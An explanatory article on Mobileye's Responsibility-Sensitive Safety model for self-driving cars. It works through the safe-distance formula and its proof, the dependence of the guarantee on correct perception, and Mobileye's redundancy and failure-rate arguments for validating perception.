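# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and safety guarantees that hold only if perception is correct

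## What the driving model proves and what it assumes

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of safe driving for automated vehicles. Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published it in 2017. The model specifies how much distance a car must keep from other road users and what it must do when that distance becomes too short. It includes a proof that a car that follows these rules will never cause a crash. The proof covers only the car's decisions. It assumes that the car has a correct description of the road scene, but that description comes from cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and fallible software that interprets their signals. People have disagreed ever since about how useful such a proof is when perception can be wrong, and the same problem now arises for other robots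 whose safety checks depend on learned models.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, divide a self-driving car's work into three stages. Sensing, or perception, turns raw sensor and map data into a sensing state. This state lists the lanes, vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and obstacles around the car, along with their positions and speeds and the rules on who has priority. Planning, which they call driving policy, turns the sensing state into a command, such as to accelerate or brake by a certain amount over the next second. Acting, or actuation, carries out the command through the engine, brakes and steering. They set this last stage aside because control theory already covers it well.

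RSS belongs to the planning stage. It limits the commands that a driving policy may issue, no matter how engineers built the policy. It does not choose a route or decide when to overtake.

No set of limits can keep a car out of every crash. On a motorway, a car in the middle lane can have traffic ahead, behind and on both sides, and if those drivers all close in on it there is nowhere to go. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim at something weaker: the car should never cause a crash, and it should make up for the reasonable mistakes of others. They take this standard from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their acts could harm others, and they present RSS as one formal interpretation of it. Five common-sense rules form the starting point:

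1. Do not hit the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

Turning these rules into mathematics is hard because the result has to allow normal driving. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would need to adjust their speed would satisfy any reading of the duty of care, but it would never change lanes in dense traffic. The rules must also be checkable. A manoeuvre that looks harmless might lead to a crash many seconds later, and a check that had to follow every possible future could not finish in time. RSS avoids this problem by defining safety so that a condition on the present moment is enough to establish safety in the future.

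### The safe distance

The simplest case has two cars in a single lane, driving in the same direction, with no reversing. The rear car has to keep far enough back that it can stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. Write v for the speed of the rear car, u for the speed of the front car, and ρ (rho) for the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake. Let a be the most that the rear car might accelerate during that delay, b the braking that it will then achieve at the least, and B the hardest braking expected of the front car. The safe distance d is:

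d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

The first term is the distance the rear car covers during the response time at its present speed. The second is the extra distance it covers if it is accelerating during that time, which is the worst case. By the end of the delay its speed has risen to v + aρ, and the third term is its stopping distance from that speed. The last term, the front car's stopping distance, is subtracted because the front car also moves forward before it stops. If the sum is negative, as it can be when the front car is much faster, the safe distance is zero.

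One car follows another, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it accelerates at no more than 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10 m during the response time, plus 0.25 m from accelerating, and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 m to stop, while the front car needs 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 m. If the front car were standing still, the 25 m would not be subtracted and the safe distance would be 65.4 m.

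Response time strongly affects the safe distance. Hasuo's introduction to the model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), cites the same three acceleration values with a response time of 0.3 s, which reduces the safe distance at 20 m/s to 34.1 m.

The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before then. The gap shrinks whenever the rear car is faster. Because the rear car is assumed to brake more gently than the front car (b is smaller than B), once it is faster it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and checking those two moments is enough. Hasuo points out that this argument depends on b being smaller than B. If the rear car braked harder, the gap could be smallest partway through braking and then widen.

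### The proof by induction

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance, and the moment it becomes dangerous is the danger threshold. The rear car must then follow rules called its proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b for as long as the danger lasts, and if it stops, it must not start again until the gap is safe.

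The proof works by induction from one safe moment to the next. Suppose the situation is not dangerous now and no crash has happened so far. If the gap never falls below the safe distance, no crash can follow, since two cars cannot touch without first being too close. If it does, the proper response begins at the first moment it falls below. The formula covers exactly this sequence of delay and braking, so the cars do not collide during the response. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the rear car stops and waits until the gap is safe before setting off. In both cases the situation is no longer dangerous and no crash has happened, so the same reasoning applies again. The induction starts with a car that has not yet moved. Such a car has not hit anyone from behind, and the proper response forbids it to set off in a dangerous situation.

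Under this definition, a situation can be dangerous even when a crash is still avoidable. In the worked example, half a second after the front car slams on its brakes, the rear car is travelling at 21 m/s, the front car at 16 m/s, and the gap is 39.1 m. The situation is dangerous because the safe distance at those speeds is 55.3 m. But if the rear car now brakes at 4 m/s², it will still stop just short of the front car.

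A car following RSS works out its proper response to each other road user separately and obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. This works only because the limits never contradict each other. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between a braking vehicle and a tailgater would have to brake and accelerate at once, and the proof would fail.

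### Lanes, junctions and hidden road users

The model also defines a safe lateral distance, long enough that if both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct, a small margin remains between them. The definitions ignore small wobbles because no car holds a perfectly straight line. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it, so a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short. The proper response depends on which distance became too short last. A car following another in the same lane is already too close laterally, so if the gap ahead becomes too short, the proper response is to brake. If two cars are side by side and drift too close, the proper response is to stop the drift.

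At junctions, the definitions also account for priority. A car on the route without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other route. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a traffic light as giving one route priority over another, but having priority doesn't always allow a car to proceed. If a car that entered the junction earlier is still stuck there, a driver with a green light must stop if there is enough room to do so. When a car cannot know which route another driver will take, it must respect the limits for every possible route.

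The same scheme applies to pedestrians, with different parameters. If someone standing on a residential street has a response time of half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², the formula gives 50 cm, and cars must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around the person. If someone is waiting at a crossing on a red light, the car may pass at normal speed on the assumption that the person will stay on the pavement. If the person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible.

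RSS lets a car assume that hidden road users move within certain speed limits, which depend on the place and on who has priority. Without this assumption, a planner would have to allow for a speeding car behind every building and could never join a main road. RSS also lets a car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Otherwise, a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay about 45 m behind every vehicle in case that vehicle was hiding a stationary one, and drivers often follow more closely than that. This second assumption can be false, as when the vehicle ahead swerves at the last moment and uncovers a stopped car.

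Finally, if another driver does not respond properly and a crash is coming, the car must take evasive action, provided it can find a manoeuvre that breaks none of its duties to anyone else.

In the narrow technical sense used here, a road user is responsible for a crash if it did not comply with its proper response. When nothing blocks the view, any collision between two road users implies that at least one of them failed to comply. When the view is blocked, according to the paper, a crash may have no clear culprit, as when the swerving driver in the last example was not part of the collision. The paper also proves that if everybody complied, there would be no crashes, even where road users are hidden from each other. It calls this result utopia.

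Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object to the pairwise scheme. They translated some of the rules into deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions, and derived from them that a car may help cause a crash between two others. For example, a car that brakes repeatedly may lead the driver behind to do the same until a third driver runs into the second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could reply that the third driver must have been too close or too slow to brake, and is therefore responsible. That is correct within the model, but it supports the objection, because the theorem covers only crashes that involve the car itself, and a car can satisfy it while making the traffic around it less safe. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also left out the rules on limited visibility and evasive action, which they considered too vague to formalize. The 2017 paper does define both, though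 its definition for hidden road users depends on speed limits that it leaves others to specify.

### What the theorem assumes

The largest assumption is that the sensing state represents the surroundings faithfully and without limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make it explicitly when they turn to driving policy, and they postpone the effect of errors. Every quantity in the definitions comes from this state: the gap, both speeds, each vehicle's lane and each route's priority. The rules for hidden road users also rely on the assumption, because they apply to areas that the car has identified as hidden from view, and perception has to report the parked van or fence that blocks the view. No RSS rule covers a cyclist in plain sight whom the software fails to detect.

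The guarantee requires other road users' behaviour to stay within bounds. In the worked example, the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops after 20 m rather than 25 m, and a rear car that started 40.4 m back and followed every RSS rule still hits the stationary car at about 6 m/s. A higher value of B would cover this case but require longer gaps. At the limit, the car has to treat everyone ahead as stationary, which requires the 65.4 m gap given above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues see no technical way to settle this trade-off and want regulators to fix the values. Similar bounds apply to sideways acceleration and the speed of hidden vehicles. Some events fall outside any bound, such as Hasuo's example of a comet hitting the front car and bringing it to a sudden halt.

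The guarantee also assumes that the planner has correct values for the car's own braking and response time. If worn brakes deliver 3 m/s² where the planner assumes 4, the braking distance in the example grows from 55.1 m to 73.5 m, an increase far larger than the margin. A wet road or a downhill slope can have the same effect. The response time includes the time the car needs to detect a change. If it takes a full second to detect the brake lights ahead and react, the safe distance is 56.5 m, and a car that keeps 40.4 m is too close. Slow detection can therefore invalidate the guarantee even when the detection is correct.

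Finally, RSS assumes that the hardware and software work. The paper separates functional safety, which concerns broken components and programming errors, from nominal safety, which concerns whether a system that works as designed makes safe decisions. Car makers already have a standard for functional safety, ISO 26262. RSS addresses only nominal safety, so it does not cover a burst tyre or a bug in the planner.

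A proof of this form guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold, chiefly the assumption that perception is correct. The consequences depend on which assumption fails. If the front car brakes harder than the agreed limit, a crash may follow, but the rear car has complied with its proper response and is not responsible under the model's definition. If the rear car's perception misses the front car, the rear car does not brake when it should and is responsible for what happens. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list sensing mistakes, along with hardware and software failures, as ways a car with a provably safe policy can still cause a crash. The headline claim that a compliant car never causes a crash therefore holds when others misbehave, but not when the car's own perception is wrong.

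### Four kinds of perception error

The paper sorts perception errors into four kinds. The system can miss an object, report a ghost (an object that is not there), measure a real object's position or speed wrongly, or detect an object but mistake its meaning, for example by reading a red traffic light as green.

A perception error matters for safety only if it changes whether the car classifies the situation as dangerous. In a safety-critical miss, the car classifies a dangerous situation as harmless and does not respond. In a safety-critical ghost, it classifies a harmless situation as dangerous and brakes unnecessarily, which at high speed can cause a crash with a vehicle close behind. Missed objects usually lead to safety-critical misses and ghost objects to safety-critical ghosts, but the other two kinds of error can produce either.

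The effect of a measurement error depends on its size. In the worked example, suppose the front car is travelling at 10 m/s but perception reports 20 m/s. The true safe distance is 59.1 m, but the planner calculates 40.4 m and would accept a gap of 50 m as safe. An error of 1 m/s in the same direction shifts the safe distance by only 2.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that ordinary measurement errors rarely matter because passengers' comfort already keeps the car well away from the limit. This is plausible for errors of around 1 m/s, but the comfort margin offers no protection against errors as large as 10 m/s.

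An error can also be small in metres and still change what the car must do. The paper describes a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If perception misplaces that vehicle by 5 m, the error is under 3.5 per cent of the distance. Yet 5 m sideways is the difference between a vehicle in the car's own lane, for which it must start braking at 3 m/s² at once, and one parked at the roadside, for which it need not brake hard. The paper concludes that engineers should measure position relative to the lanes, because the planner's decisions depend on lanes.

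The proof assumes that the car knows who has priority. At a junction, the definitions use priority to determine who has to brake, so a car that misreads the light may measure every position and speed correctly and still be wrong about whether it has to brake. Mobileye argues separately, on statistical grounds, that perception can be made reliable enough for this, but the theorem does not support that argument.

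### What computers have checked

The proofs in the 2017 paper were written by hand. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) checks part of the model by computer, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It models driving as a loop. If the gap is at least the safe distance, each car picks any acceleration within its limits. Otherwise the cars carry out the proper response. Both cars then move according to the equations of motion, and the loop repeats. The prover confirmed that no run of this loop ends in a collision, whether the cars are driving in the same direction or towards each other.

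They also proved that the formula gives the shortest distance that is safe under the model's assumptions. If the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. The gaps that RSS produces are long because it assumes the worst case for braking and response time, and no other derivation from the same assumptions could shorten them.

Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways motion to future work, because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping and their proof method does not carry over directly. Their proofs also leave out junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. Their work therefore adds no machine-checked support to the original argument in most of the situations that make city driving difficult.

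Strauss and Mitsch add runtime monitors, small programs derived from the verified model that raise an alarm when the cars' behaviour departs from it. In one of their simulations, a faulty controller accelerates for one step too long, and the monitor flags the violation before the collision. The monitor inserts measured values into a formula, so it can catch a planner that disobeys the rules or motion that does not match the equations, but not a vehicle that perception never reported, because it has no measurements for that vehicle.

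The proof relies on a condition that stays true throughout the loop. If the rear car braked at its guaranteed rate from now on and the front car braked as hard as it could, the rear car would stop behind the front car. For two cars at 20 m/s in the worked example, this requires a gap of 25 m, and the remaining 15.4 m of the safe distance allow for the response time. Roboticists would call the set of states that meet this condition a safe set, which a safety mechanism is built to keep the robot inside. That mechanism is called a safety filter, and it changes the robot's commands at runtime when they would take it out of the safe set. RSS can act as a safety filter for a car by making it brake.

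### The IEEE standard

An industry standard, IEEE 2846-2022, now covers the bounds on other people's behaviour. The engineers' association IEEE (2022) published it in April of that year and lists it as active. It defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers of safety models have to consider in a set of driving scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates "reasonably foreseeable" with the question of whether a driver passing a pedestrian would allow for the pedestrian jumping sideways into the road at any moment or go by experience of what pedestrians usually do. The standard does not favour any particular technology, and RSS is one of the models to which such assumptions apply.

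In a May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment to the standard, 2846a, that covers additional scenarios and road users. The approved draft was then on sale, and the formal version was due that summer. A companion document, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, gives guidance on applying the assumptions, including how to choose suitable values and update them as a traffic scene develops. That guidance would hardly be needed if the 2022 standard had fixed the values, so the regulatory agreement on braking and response values that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped for is at best half complete.

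According to IEEE's working group on behavioural safety, the standard does not cover sources of uncertainty such as prediction or perception errors, and it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A developer can account for every assumption in the standard, in every scenario it covers, and still release a car that fails to detect the vehicle in front.

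## Mobileye's case for proving decisions and measuring perception

Mobileye holds a self-driving car's driving policy and its perception system to different standards. The driving policy must never cause a crash, and the company relies on the RSS proof for that. No comparable proof exists for perception. For perception, Mobileye aims for the longest possible mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time from one failure to the next, and proposes to establish it by testing. The company begins its case for this split by calculating how far a car would have to drive before its mileage could show that it was safe.

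### Thirty billion miles

The direct way to test a self-driving car is to drive it and count the crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers in the United States at one per million hours. They assume that society will accept self-driving cars only if the rate falls a thousandfold, to one per billion hours, a level they take from air bags and aviation. Verifying that rate on the road would take more than a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. Showing that a car is as safe as a human driver would take 30 million miles.

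The calculation depends on a lemma about a car with probability p of a fatal accident in each hour. The chance that it drives 1/p hours without one is (1 − p) raised to the power 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this chance is at least e⁻², or about 14 per cent, and for very small p it is close to 37 per cent. A car that kills someone once in 10⁹ hours on average therefore has a better than one-in-three chance of a clean record after 10⁹ hours, so a test of that length cannot reliably distinguish it from a car that never crashes. To rule out such a car with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would have to drive about three times as far without a fatal accident, which makes thirty billion miles the low end of what the test requires.

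The count also starts again whenever the planning software changes, because even one altered line of code might introduce a failure that could not have appeared in the earlier miles. Some miles are also weaker evidence than others, since a company can reach a large total on empty roads, where other drivers never challenge the car's decisions.

Developers have tried several ways to avoid the problem, and the 2017 paper objects to each. Some count disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over to prevent an accident. Disengagements are more frequent than crashes, so the data builds up faster, but the count depends on how difficult the roads are, and near-accidents may not reliably predict the rare cases that end in a crash. Others test the car on a set of scenarios. A car that passes may have learned to handle those scenarios without driving well in general, much as a machine-learning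 model can overfit its test set.

A simulator could supply the miles more easily, but engineers would have to show that it matches reality. Suppose they have checked it for one driving policy, and the simulated and real accident rates agree to within 10⁻⁹. They then change the policy, and with a probability of 10⁻⁸ the new one does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The earlier check didn't test how the simulator models people's reactions to that manoeuvre, so it gives no assurance that the simulator will reproduce the crash. Checking the simulator again for the new policy is as hard as checking the policy itself.

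The required mileage is so large because the target is a thousandfold improvement on human drivers. About 270 cars driving ten hours a day could cover 30 million miles in a year, so a commercial fleet could test for parity with human drivers by mileage alone. But testing has to restart when the software changes, so a company that revises its planner every few weeks would need another 30 million miles each time, even to test for parity.

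### Why perception can be measured

In an undated outline of its safety methodology, Mobileye argues that perception is easier to test than driving policy because it concerns the present. Two people looking at a scene will agree on whether there is a car ahead, so engineers can compare the system's output with this ground truth and count the errors. Driving policy concerns what will happen next, which depends partly on what the car itself does. One person may think a car should yield at a junction, while another thinks it should go first to avoid blocking traffic. No fact about the scene settles the disagreement, and anyone who judges the decision after a crash has the benefit of hindsight.

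The company adds that reducing perception errors always makes a car better, but making it drive more cautiously involves a trade-off. On a residential street with parked cars on both sides, the safest policy would be to creep along in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out from between them. People don't drive that way because they accept some risk to get where they are going. Mobileye wants regulators to decide how much risk is reasonable.

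Engineers can also test perception on recordings, which Mobileye calls open-loop validation. After changing the vehicle detector, they can run the new version on old footage and compare its output with what was on the road. They cannot test a new planner this way. If the recorded car waited at a junction and the new planner would have pulled out, the footage doesn't show how other drivers would have responded. Mobileye has a commercial advantage in this kind of testing because its driver-assistance systems are already in customers' cars and, by its own account, give it access to data from billions of miles.

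Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that a car's own driving affects what its sensors detect, but they want to build the test data from recordings of many human drivers, because data from the car's own policy would require new road tests after each change. They argue that any reasonable policy changes the distribution of scenes only slightly, and that data augmentation (altering recorded data to create more examples) can compensate for the difference. Testing perception separately from driving decisions depends on that claim, and they offer no measurements to support it.

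For everyday errors, the paper uses a softer standard from learning theory, called "probably approximately correct". The planner scores each possible action by how well it will turn out in the long run and picks the one with the highest score. If its sensing state is imperfect, it may pick a different action. Perception passes if, with probability at least 1 − δ, that action's score against the true scene is within a tolerance ε of the best action's score. Engineers can set several pairs of ε and δ, with a smaller δ for gross mistakes than for mild ones. The test is stricter than comfort requires, because a system would technically fail if it missed a slower car 100 metres ahead for a tenth of a second, even though no passenger would notice.

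Mobileye therefore aims for zero failures in the driving policy, which it describes as a mean time between failures (MTBF) "at infinity". RSS makes this conceivable because it replaces predictions about other drivers with worst-case bounds, and because a failure then means a breach of defined rules. For perception, Mobileye aims for the highest MTBF it can reach.

An independent modelling study gives some support to Mobileye's emphasis on driving policy. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) varied the failure rate of a car's policy from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, counting only failures after perception had detected a hazard correctly and in time. Other parameters hardly affected the overall risk. Perception failures were rare in the model, so most accidents began with a hazard that the car had detected but mishandled. The result shows why a proof about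 decisions is valuable once perception is good, but the model assumed good perception.

### Two votes out of three

Testing perception to the same standard raises the mileage problem again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the probability of a crash from a safety-critical error to be 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the same lemma, demonstrating that rate directly would take more than 10⁹ hours of recordings. The average American driver spends fewer than 300 hours a year on the road, so this is equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. A single system that accurate would also be very hard to build.

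Mobileye's solution is to build three perception subsystems that use different technology. Each classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority. The system then makes a safety-critical miss only if at least two subsystems miss the danger, and a safety-critical ghost only if at least two raise a false alarm.

The bound on such errors takes only a few steps to derive:

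1. Let p be the highest probability, per hour of driving, that any one subsystem has a safety-critical miss.
2. The whole system misses only if subsystems 1 and 2 both miss, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The probability of a miss is therefore no greater than the sum of the probabilities for these three pairs. (The sum counts the case where all three miss more than once, which only makes the bound more cautious.)
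3. If two subsystems fail independently, the probability that both miss is at most p × p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask for less. They assume that any two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would, which makes the probability for each pair at most cp².
4. Adding the three pairs gives 3cp² for misses.
5. If p also bounds each subsystem's rate of safety-critical ghosts, and the same assumption about c holds for them, ghosts contribute another 3cp². The probability of either kind of error is at most 6cp².

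The paper calls the assumption in the third step one-sided approximate independence. Fully independent subsystems satisfy it with c = 1, while c = 10 would allow joint failures up to ten times as often. The assumption sets only an upper limit on joint failures because the vote is safer when subsystems tend to fail at different times.

Suppose that safety-critical misses and safety-critical ghosts each occur at most once per 100,000 hours in each subsystem, so that p = 10⁻⁵, and that c = 1. The bound is then 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the target of 10⁻⁹. Engineers can therefore test each subsystem separately for one error in 100,000 hours instead of having to demonstrate one error in a billion hours. The paper concludes that on the order of 10⁵ hours of data are enough. About 330 American drivers together drive that many hours in a year.

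The lemma about clean records also applies to this figure. A subsystem with an error rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 37 per cent chance of running 10⁵ hours without an error. Meeting the 10⁻⁹ target with c = 1 and 95 per cent confidence in each error rate takes about 230,000 error-free hours for each subsystem. At the same confidence level, the direct test would take three billion hours instead of one billion, which is still more than ten thousand times as long as the test of each subsystem.

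However, the margin for dependence is small. If p is 10⁻⁵ and c is 2, the bound is 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, slightly above the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons to expect c to be small but do not report a measured value.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW used the same kind of reasoning to assess a system that takes over from the driver in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, three sensors of different kinds are tested in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and miss none, one and two respectively. If the failures are independent, a two-out-of-three vote will miss about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss, a hundred times as many.

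Werling and colleagues say that the example assumes that sensors fail independently, and their framework has a separate step for analysing sensors that tend to fail together. They also say that no current perception system is certain to meet a requirement such as detecting every pedestrian within 50 metres and locating them to within a metre. Their work supports Mobileye's decision to measure perception and its arithmetic for combining sensors, but it does not show how well Mobileye's own sensors perform.

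### Why the sensors might fail separately

The argument that camera and radar errors are nearly independent is based on the physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can mistake irrelevant metal objects for obstacles, whereas a camera performs worse in bad weather but is not especially affected by metal objects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the two sensors' errors as completely uncorrelated.

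Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the weather causes opposite errors in the two sensors. A camera in fog tends to miss real objects, whereas a lidar picks up reflections from particles in the air and reports ghosts, objects that do not exist. Because misses and ghosts count separately in the vote, a camera miss and a lidar ghost do not add up to a majority for either error.

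They also consider whether heavy fog might cause two subsystems to report a ghost at once. They argue that the affected sensors will already have flagged high speeds and lane changes as dangerous, so the car will be driving slowly and unnecessary braking will do little harm. This is a sensible way to drive in fog, but it means that the harm from a perception error depends partly on how the policy has been driving, which makes perception and policy harder to assess separately.

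These reasons all concern the sensors, but each subsystem also contains software that learns from examples. Software written and trained separately may still fail on the same unusual object because it was missing from every training set. The paper calls for independently engineered subsystems, which would reduce this danger without removing it. Only data on joint failures can show how close c is to 1.

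### True Redundancy

A self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Within a week, Shashua wrote in *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that detecting and classifying objects was an autonomous vehicle's most basic ability and was still challenging. By December 2020, Mobileye was developing two completely separate self-driving systems, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar, according to its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020).

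Makers of cars with several kinds of sensor often combine the signals early to build a single model of the surroundings. A camera might identify an object while a radar supplies its speed, so if one sensor fails, part of the model is missing. Mobileye's page *True Redundancy* describes a different arrangement, in which a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel each have to detect everything and build a complete model. Mobileye has built a development car for each channel to show that either can drive alone. The production vehicle relies mainly on the camera channel, and the radar-lidar channel is added to raise the mean time between failures (MTBF).

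There is also redundancy within the channels. In the methodology outline's example, one algorithm in the camera channel recognises the pattern of a vehicle in a single image, and another works out the vehicle's position by triangulation from several cameras. Mobileye also uses detailed maps, which it compiles from data sent by customers' cars. The 2017 paper describes these maps as a second source of information on everything static, such as lanes and kerbs, but they cannot help detect moving road users such as cyclists.

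Shashua says that separate channels take far less data to validate, and that if one breaks down the car can keep driving on the other, whereas a car with a single fused model has to stop at once. Mobileye also has a commercial motive, because it can sell the camera channel by itself as a driver-assistance product.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, an undated set of company slides, add an argument about training. They consider a toy problem in which three sensors each independently give the wrong answer with a small probability ε. Radar and lidar give their answers directly, but the camera's answer is the product of three numbers, which makes it much harder to learn. If engineers train a model for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error falls to the order of ε². If they train one network on all the inputs together, its error stays at ε for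 about T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera task alone. If ε is one in a thousand, that is a thousand times as long. The network quickly learns to rely on the easy sensors, and after that it learns about the camera only from the rare cases where they fail.

This is a good reason to train the channels separately, provided their failures are independent. Failures in the toy problem are independent by construction, so it is no evidence that real cameras, radars and lidars fail independently.

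Two channels also give a weaker guarantee than the three-way vote, because two cannot form a majority when they disagree. In its methodology outline, Mobileye calculates the chance of missing a critical object by multiplying the two channels' chances of missing it. That is correct if the channels are independent and the car reacts whenever either one reports the object. But under that rule a ghost in either channel makes the car brake, so the false alarm rates add up. If each channel makes each kind of error with probability p = 10⁻⁵ per hour, the car would miss a danger about once in 10¹⁰ hours and brake for a ghost about once in 50,000 hours. If it reacted only when both channels agreed, the two rates would be reversed. The three-way vote in the 2017 paper makes both errors rare at once.

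Radar and lidar measure distance and movement but cannot detect whether a traffic light is red or green, so the system in the 2017 paper uses cameras for traffic lights. Mobileye describes both channels as sensing every element of the environment, but it does not explain on its True Redundancy page how the radar-lidar channel could detect the colour of a light. If only the camera channel can do so, the system has no second channel to check its reading.

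### The figures Mobileye has given

Mobileye's MTBF figures are mostly targets. *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, published by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, gives the most detailed reasoning, from the viewpoint of a large fleet's operator. If every car on the road had ten times the MTBF of a human driver, society would gain enormously, but the operator would face an accident every day. The essay treats a thousand times the human MTBF, which would mean one accident a quarter, as the minimum acceptable. It puts this target at 50 million hours between failures and concludes that perception has to be redundant, because even collecting enough data to check such a figure is impractical.

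If two channels fail independently and the system fails only when both do, each needs a mean time between failures of only about 7,000 hours for the pair to reach about 50 million hours, since 7,000 squared is 49 million. The 7,000-hour figure is calculated from the target using the multiplication rule and is not a measurement of either channel.

On its True Redundancy page, Mobileye estimates that a car with early sensor fusion would need hundreds of millions of hours of validation data after every software update, while tens of thousands of hours would be enough to validate a single channel. These figures follow the same pattern, since 20,000 squared is 400 million. The saving is as large as claimed only if the failure rates of the two channels can be multiplied.

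The statements also refer to different kinds of failure. The 2017 target of 10⁹ hours refers to a fatality or an accident that the car causes, depending on the passage, while the fleet calculation covers accidents in general. In the methodology outline, a perception error is one that "inevitably leads to a crash", and the company suggests the human MTBF as a starting point for regulators. Comparing a future test result with Mobileye's target will therefore require knowing which target and which kind of failure the company means.

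### Reasonable and unreasonable risk

In November 2024 Mobileye published a framework for the whole vehicle, *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Moran Molnar, Ilai Granot, Almog Shany and Amnon Shashua. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) introduced it with two principles. The first is that the mean time between failures (MTBF) of the whole system must be at least as good as the human statistics. The second is that the system must eliminate unreasonable risk, and its provider must be open about where the line lies between reasonable and unreasonable risk. According to *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, aeemobility's summary of the paper, the provider must also disclose how it avoids unreasonable risks.

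The first principle requires parity with human drivers, whereas the goal in the 2017 paper was a thousandfold improvement. This lower target makes a mileage count feasible. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not regard parity as enough. Drunk, distracted and reckless drivers raise the human accident rate, and those causes do not excuse a machine for crashing as often. People also judge drivers by whether they take care, not just by how often they crash.

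The second principle covers errors too rare to show up in an average. Driving Vision News' notes on Shashua's talk at CES 2025, *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, give the example of a baby lying on the road. This is so rare that a car that never recognised one could still have an excellent MTBF. But engineers can reproduce the failure on a test track at any time, and nobody would forgive a company that had not tested for it. Shashua's example of a reasonable risk, by contrast, is two tyres going flat at the same time.

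The talk described different remedies for different kinds of error. For reproducible errors that amount to an unreasonable risk, Mobileye follows ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when perception or decision-making falls short even though nothing has broken. Engineers look for these situations and fix the failures one by one. Shashua calls the remaining rare and unpredictable errors black swans. No one can list them in advance, so the company relies on redundancy to ensure that the car fails only if at least two subsystems fail.

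This is an improvement on the 2017 scheme, in which perception had to meet only a statistical standard. It also requires more judgement, because somebody has to think of the baby on the road before anyone can test for it, and somebody has to decide which rare events a careful manufacturer should have foreseen. In the methodology outline, Mobileye wants regulators to define reasonable risk. Under the 2024 principle, the provider should state where it has drawn the line, so outsiders can criticise the choice, but the company makes it first.

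### When the subsystems disagree

A majority vote works only for questions with a yes or no answer, such as whether the car should brake hard. If three subsystems each predict where the lane runs, they may give three different curves, leaving no majority. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a rule for such cases called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary system predicts where the lane is, and the Guardian checks whether that prediction is valid. If the Guardian accepts the prediction, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the prediction of the third system, the Fallback.

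They state that this rule is as good as a majority vote. If each system fails with a probability of at most ε and the failures are independent, the combined error is of the order of ε². Going through the cases shows why:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it. Both have failed.
- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian rightly rejects it, but the Fallback is wrong too. The Primary and the Fallback have failed.
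- The Primary is right and the Guardian wrongly rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong. The Guardian and the Fallback have failed.

A bad outcome requires at least two of the three to fail, so its total probability is at most 3ε², the same bound as for a vote on one kind of error.

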